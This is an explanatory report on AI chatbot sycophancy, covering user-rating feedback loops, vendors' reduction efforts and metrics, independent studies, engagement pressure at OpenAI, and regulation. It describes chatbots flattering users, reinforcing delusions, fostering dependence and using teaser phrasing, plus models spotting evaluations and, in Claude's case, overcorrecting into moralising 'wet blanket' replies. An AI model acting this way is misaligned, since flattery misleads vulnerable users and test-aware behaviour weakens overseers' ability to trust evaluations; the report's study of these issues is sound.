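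So overall, this preference model neither favored nor penalized the disempowering answers that users who clicked thumbs-up seemed to prefer. Since the test used prompts chosen to cause trouble, it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The grader also counted a broad range of answers as disempowering. In one example, a tired and hungry user with a deadline asked Claude to "just decide for me". The preference model gave a higher score to an answer that told them to eat and then work for 45 minutes than to one that gave similar advice but left the choice to them. The higher-scoring answer isn't sycophantic, and many people would have good reasons to prefer it.

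### Whether it has happened to a deployed chatbot

No published case appears to show that vulnerable users' ratings changed a chatbot in public use. GPT-4o's April 2025 update and Meta's live test come closest, because both involved training on real users' reactions. But neither OpenAI nor Meta has reported how many of those reactions came from vulnerable or validation-seeking people, or how the model would have behaved without them.

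Users' ratings can certainly reach training. Williams and colleagues show that a small group's ratings could change how a model treats that group, if enough of them reward harmful answers. Users' ratings of Claude suggest that people reward some answers that may mislead them, though the timing problem makes it unclear how strong that preference is. Nobody has shown that vulnerable people reward flattery more than others do. Sharma and colleagues compared ratings by what happened in the conversation but do not give a thumbs-up rate for vulnerable users in their text.

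If the loop operates, it probably makes chatbots more flattering towards people who resemble those who rewarded the flattery, rather than towards everyone. A small group's ratings could have this effect without outweighing everyone else's if the model could detect which users belong to the group. Such a change would hardly affect average approval or standard sycophancy scores, so the small rise in sycophancy across the industry since 2024 doesn't rule it out.

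Outsiders would have trouble detecting whether vulnerable users' ratings had made a chatbot more flattering. Williams and colleagues note that targeted behaviour may appear only in conversations like those used in training, which only the developer can see. Anthropic acknowledges that without access to company data, independent researchers must rely on the companies' own analyses or on public datasets that lean towards casual use. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data. Such access could show whether a chatbot flatters vulnerable people more than others. To trace the flattery to those users' ratings, researchers would also need to know which ratings the company trained on and how much weight it gave them.

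## What happened when developers reduced flattery

Since OpenAI withdrew HH in April 2025, it and its rivals have released several models that they say flatter less. The results of these releases are a rough test of the competing views on what causes sycophancy. If users' demand for agreement drives it, a company that reduces sycophancy should lose some usage and face pressure to reverse the change. If faults in training cause it, a fix should last. Neither result would be conclusive, because a company can resist real pressure or accidentally reintroduce a fault when training its next model.

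### The developers' own figures

OpenAI said sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5, according to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. The test used prompts that OpenAI had designed to elicit flattery, so neither figure is the rate in ordinary use.

OpenAI also seems to have measured sycophancy in ordinary use. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, an entry on a website that collects benchmark results, lists a preliminary result in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users of GPT-5 and 75% among paying users. Because this was an A/B test, a change in who was using ChatGPT can't explain the fall. But the entry gives no starting rate, so a 69% fall could be from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

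A further update on 3 October 2025 dealt with people in distress. OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the replies that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%. Those standards cover recognising distress and guiding people towards help, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday praise.

Google said in April 2026 that it had trained its chatbot Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". The Journal gave no rate for Gemini before or after the training.

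Anthropic has reported improvements on several tests. It said its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1, and it later halved the rate in relationship advice with Opus 4.7. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) gives scores from the system card, or safety report, for Opus 5.5. An automated audit of roughly 4,000 conversations per model scored unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Both are close to the best possible score, and the gap of 0.17 is hard to interpret without error margins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the two models as comparable on tests of mental health conversations.

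A company can also overcorrect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. A company that tracks only flattery would not notice this, and users who left because of it would look like users who left because they missed being flattered.

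OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) focuses more on dependence than on flattery. It includes a rule against encouraging exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of emotional reliance among under-18s, but OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases and warns that they don't show how often failures happen. No heading in the card's chapters on safety, health and alignment mentions sycophancy.

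Models may also score better partly because they can tell when they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A staged conversation about a quarrel with a spouse is probably harder for a model to spot than a staged hacking task, but nobody seems to have checked.

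### What outsiders found

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful outside comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model simulated a user with ideas about UFOs, hidden messages or a great discovery, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The team then graded every answer for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back.

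In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, while GPT-5 showed only slightly more helpful behaviour. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back, so it had improved mostly by encouraging people less rather than disagreeing with them more. The two human graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41), but the main results held with either grader.

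The team repeated the test through the API, which software developers use and most researchers test. Compared with the app, GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly there, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. A researcher who used only the API would have overstated the improvement. When the team retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed, although its name was the same. A company can evidently make or undo a fix without telling anybody.

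*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) extends the comparison between app and API to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One of its tests gives a model two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is being sycophantic, whoever was at fault. This avoids the argument over whether Reddit users' judgments are a fair human standard.

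Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to a chatbot, which is the failure most relevant to retaining users.

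*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) counted how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic. All eight closed models, which run only on their makers' services, did so on at most 17.5% of topics. Only two of the nine open-weight models were in that range, and Mistral-7B reversed its stance on 55.7%. Models with higher scores on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers, reversed their stance less often. This weighs against the idea that pleasing people always makes a model more sycophantic, though visitors who vote on a short exchange may never see the model reverse its stance.

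The results also show why one measure of sycophancy isn't enough. GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released to software developers in the same month as HH, reversed itself on only 6.7% of topics. That may be because OpenAI hadn't tuned it for ChatGPT's users, or because the test doesn't detect the gushing praise that people disliked in HH. Gemini-3-Flash had the lowest rate, 5.3%, but Google released it in December 2025, so its score is poor evidence about the training Google announced in April.

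### Code Orange

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI came under commercial pressure within weeks. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

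The memo is the best evidence that reducing flattery hurt OpenAI's business, or at least that the person responsible for ChatGPT thought so. It doesn't show by how much. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report any instruction to make the chatbot more agreeable, and Turley's team was also competing with better products from Google and others. A company could win back daily users with faster answers or better search.

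That same month Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could again be more of a friend to those who wanted one. Users could choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether it met the 5% goal. Weekly users rose from about 800 million in October 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026, so the less flattering default didn't stop ChatGPT from growing. But weekly users can rise without daily users rising if people use ChatGPT less often. For example, 800 million weekly users who each came on 3.5 days a week would average about 400 million a day, and so would 900 million who came on 3.1 days.

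Developers have had to correct flattery and related habits repeatedly since then. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", according to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*. These phrases give people a reason to send another message without agreeing with them, much as the companion apps' replies to a goodbye did. If the pressure for daily use had an effect, it may have encouraged these phrases more than praise. But nobody has published how the phrases got into the model, and raters or users could have favoured them without any engineer aiming for longer chats.

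Protests over retired models aren't a reliable sign of demand for flattery either. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, and some users have called the change painful. The complaints quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* are about intelligence, nuance, writing and cybersecurity research, not warmth.

### The October 2026 update

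On 29 October 2026 OpenAI again tried to make ChatGPT less flattering by updating GPT-6 Luna, the model for people who use ChatGPT free, on the cheaper Go plan or without logging in. The update was meant to make its answers shorter and their language less flattering. Plus and Pro subscribers get the updated model only when they use up their allowance on the main one.

Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports OpenAI's published results for the versions before and after the change. HealthBench and MentalHealthBench are OpenAI's own tests of answers about health and mental health, and higher scores are better.

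| | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The drop on MentalHealthBench is about three times the new score's standard error of 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so chance probably doesn't explain it.

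The update doesn't show that flattery made the answers better, because OpenAI changed the length and the tone together, and a shorter answer has less room for a caution about side effects. OpenAI also published no example conversations and no comparison of flattery before and after, as the website Mixed pointed out, so the update shows what OpenAI gave up but not how much less the model flatters. The update also isn't clearly a sacrifice of engagement, because shorter answers cost less to produce and these users pay little or nothing.

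### Letting users choose

Since 2025 OpenAI has increasingly let people set ChatGPT's tone. *What's New in ChatGPT?* describes a 2026 menu with styles such as Friendly, Professional, Concise and Candid, and sliders for warmth and enthusiasm. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, a new version of the Model Spec, published in October 2026, drops most of the detailed style rules and says that tone should adapt to each person's preferences.

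Surge AI, a company that supplies raters to AI developers, found that 48% of its evaluators preferred GPT-4o, 43% preferred GPT-5 and 9% had no preference. Giving users a choice therefore looks fair, since a single default would disappoint nearly half of these evaluators.

But a menu of styles can also sort people by how much they want agreement. Take the first view's example, in which 5% of users seek validation and each gives five times as much feedback as other users. Suppose that 60% of the validation seekers and 10% of other users choose a friendly style, and that the company tunes each style on its own users' ratings.

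| | One style for everyone | Friendly style | Default style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 100% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Validation-seeking share of its users | 5% | 24% | 2.3% |
| Their share of its feedback | 21% | 61% | 10% |

In the simple model, a developer who fully follows the feedback sets flattery to the level in the last row. The friendly style would then flatter almost three times as much as the single style did, and the default half as much. The average across all users would fall from 0.21 to about 0.17, so flattery would appear to be declining across the industry even though most of the people who wanted it would get far more.

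The assumption that each style is tuned separately matters a great deal, because if a style is only an instruction to one shared model, everyone's ratings are pooled. Even then, the model could learn in training to use the chosen style as a sign of what sort of answer a person tends to reward. The model that Williams and colleagues trained had to infer this from users' profiles, whereas someone who picks "friendly" has stated it directly.

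A friendly tone is different from agreement, but experiments on warmth training suggest that a company would find it hard to offer one without the other.

Surge AI's evaluators and the blind choice among three chatbots provide good evidence that people's tastes differ, but there is hardly any evidence that menus lead vulnerable or validation-seeking people to choose the more agreeable styles. The evidence from users who stayed with GPT-4o is inconclusive. A developer could test this by showing the menu to a random half of its users and comparing how often each group, and the validation-seeking people within it, received answers that endorsed a false claim. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

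### Rules on dependence

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Journal that companies will keep building chatbots to hold people on the platform "as long as engagement remains the business model". Most existing rules don't address that model. They mostly rely on telling users that they are talking to a machine, according to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*. These warnings do little to counter flattery, which swayed people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments even when they knew a machine had written the advice.

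China's interim measures on human-like AI services come closest to addressing the incentive. The measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, set emotional boundaries and call on providers to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social contact. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 was more specific. It would have barred providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. As the date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable customised humanlike agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

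The Chinese draft also required providers to get separate consent before training on users' conversations. That rule applies directly to the feedback step, but it could backfire. The study of Character.AI users suggests that attached users might be more willing than others to let a company train on their chats. If so, requiring consent would increase their share of the training data.

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Legislators removed a provision from an early version of the bill that would have restricted rewards designed to keep people engaged. Another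 bill, AB 1064, would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably prioritize validating a user's beliefs over factual accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm and how they limit use by children. The companies have to answer, but the inquiry doesn't require them to change their products.

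A lawsuit might reveal more. On 14 October 2026 Kris Mayes, the attorney general of Arizona, sued OpenAI. She accuses it of concealing features that make ChatGPT extremely compliant and sycophantic to keep users, including minors, on the platform for as long as possible. OpenAI can contest these allegations. To prove them, the state would probably need the company's internal test results, including how much more often people came back to HH.
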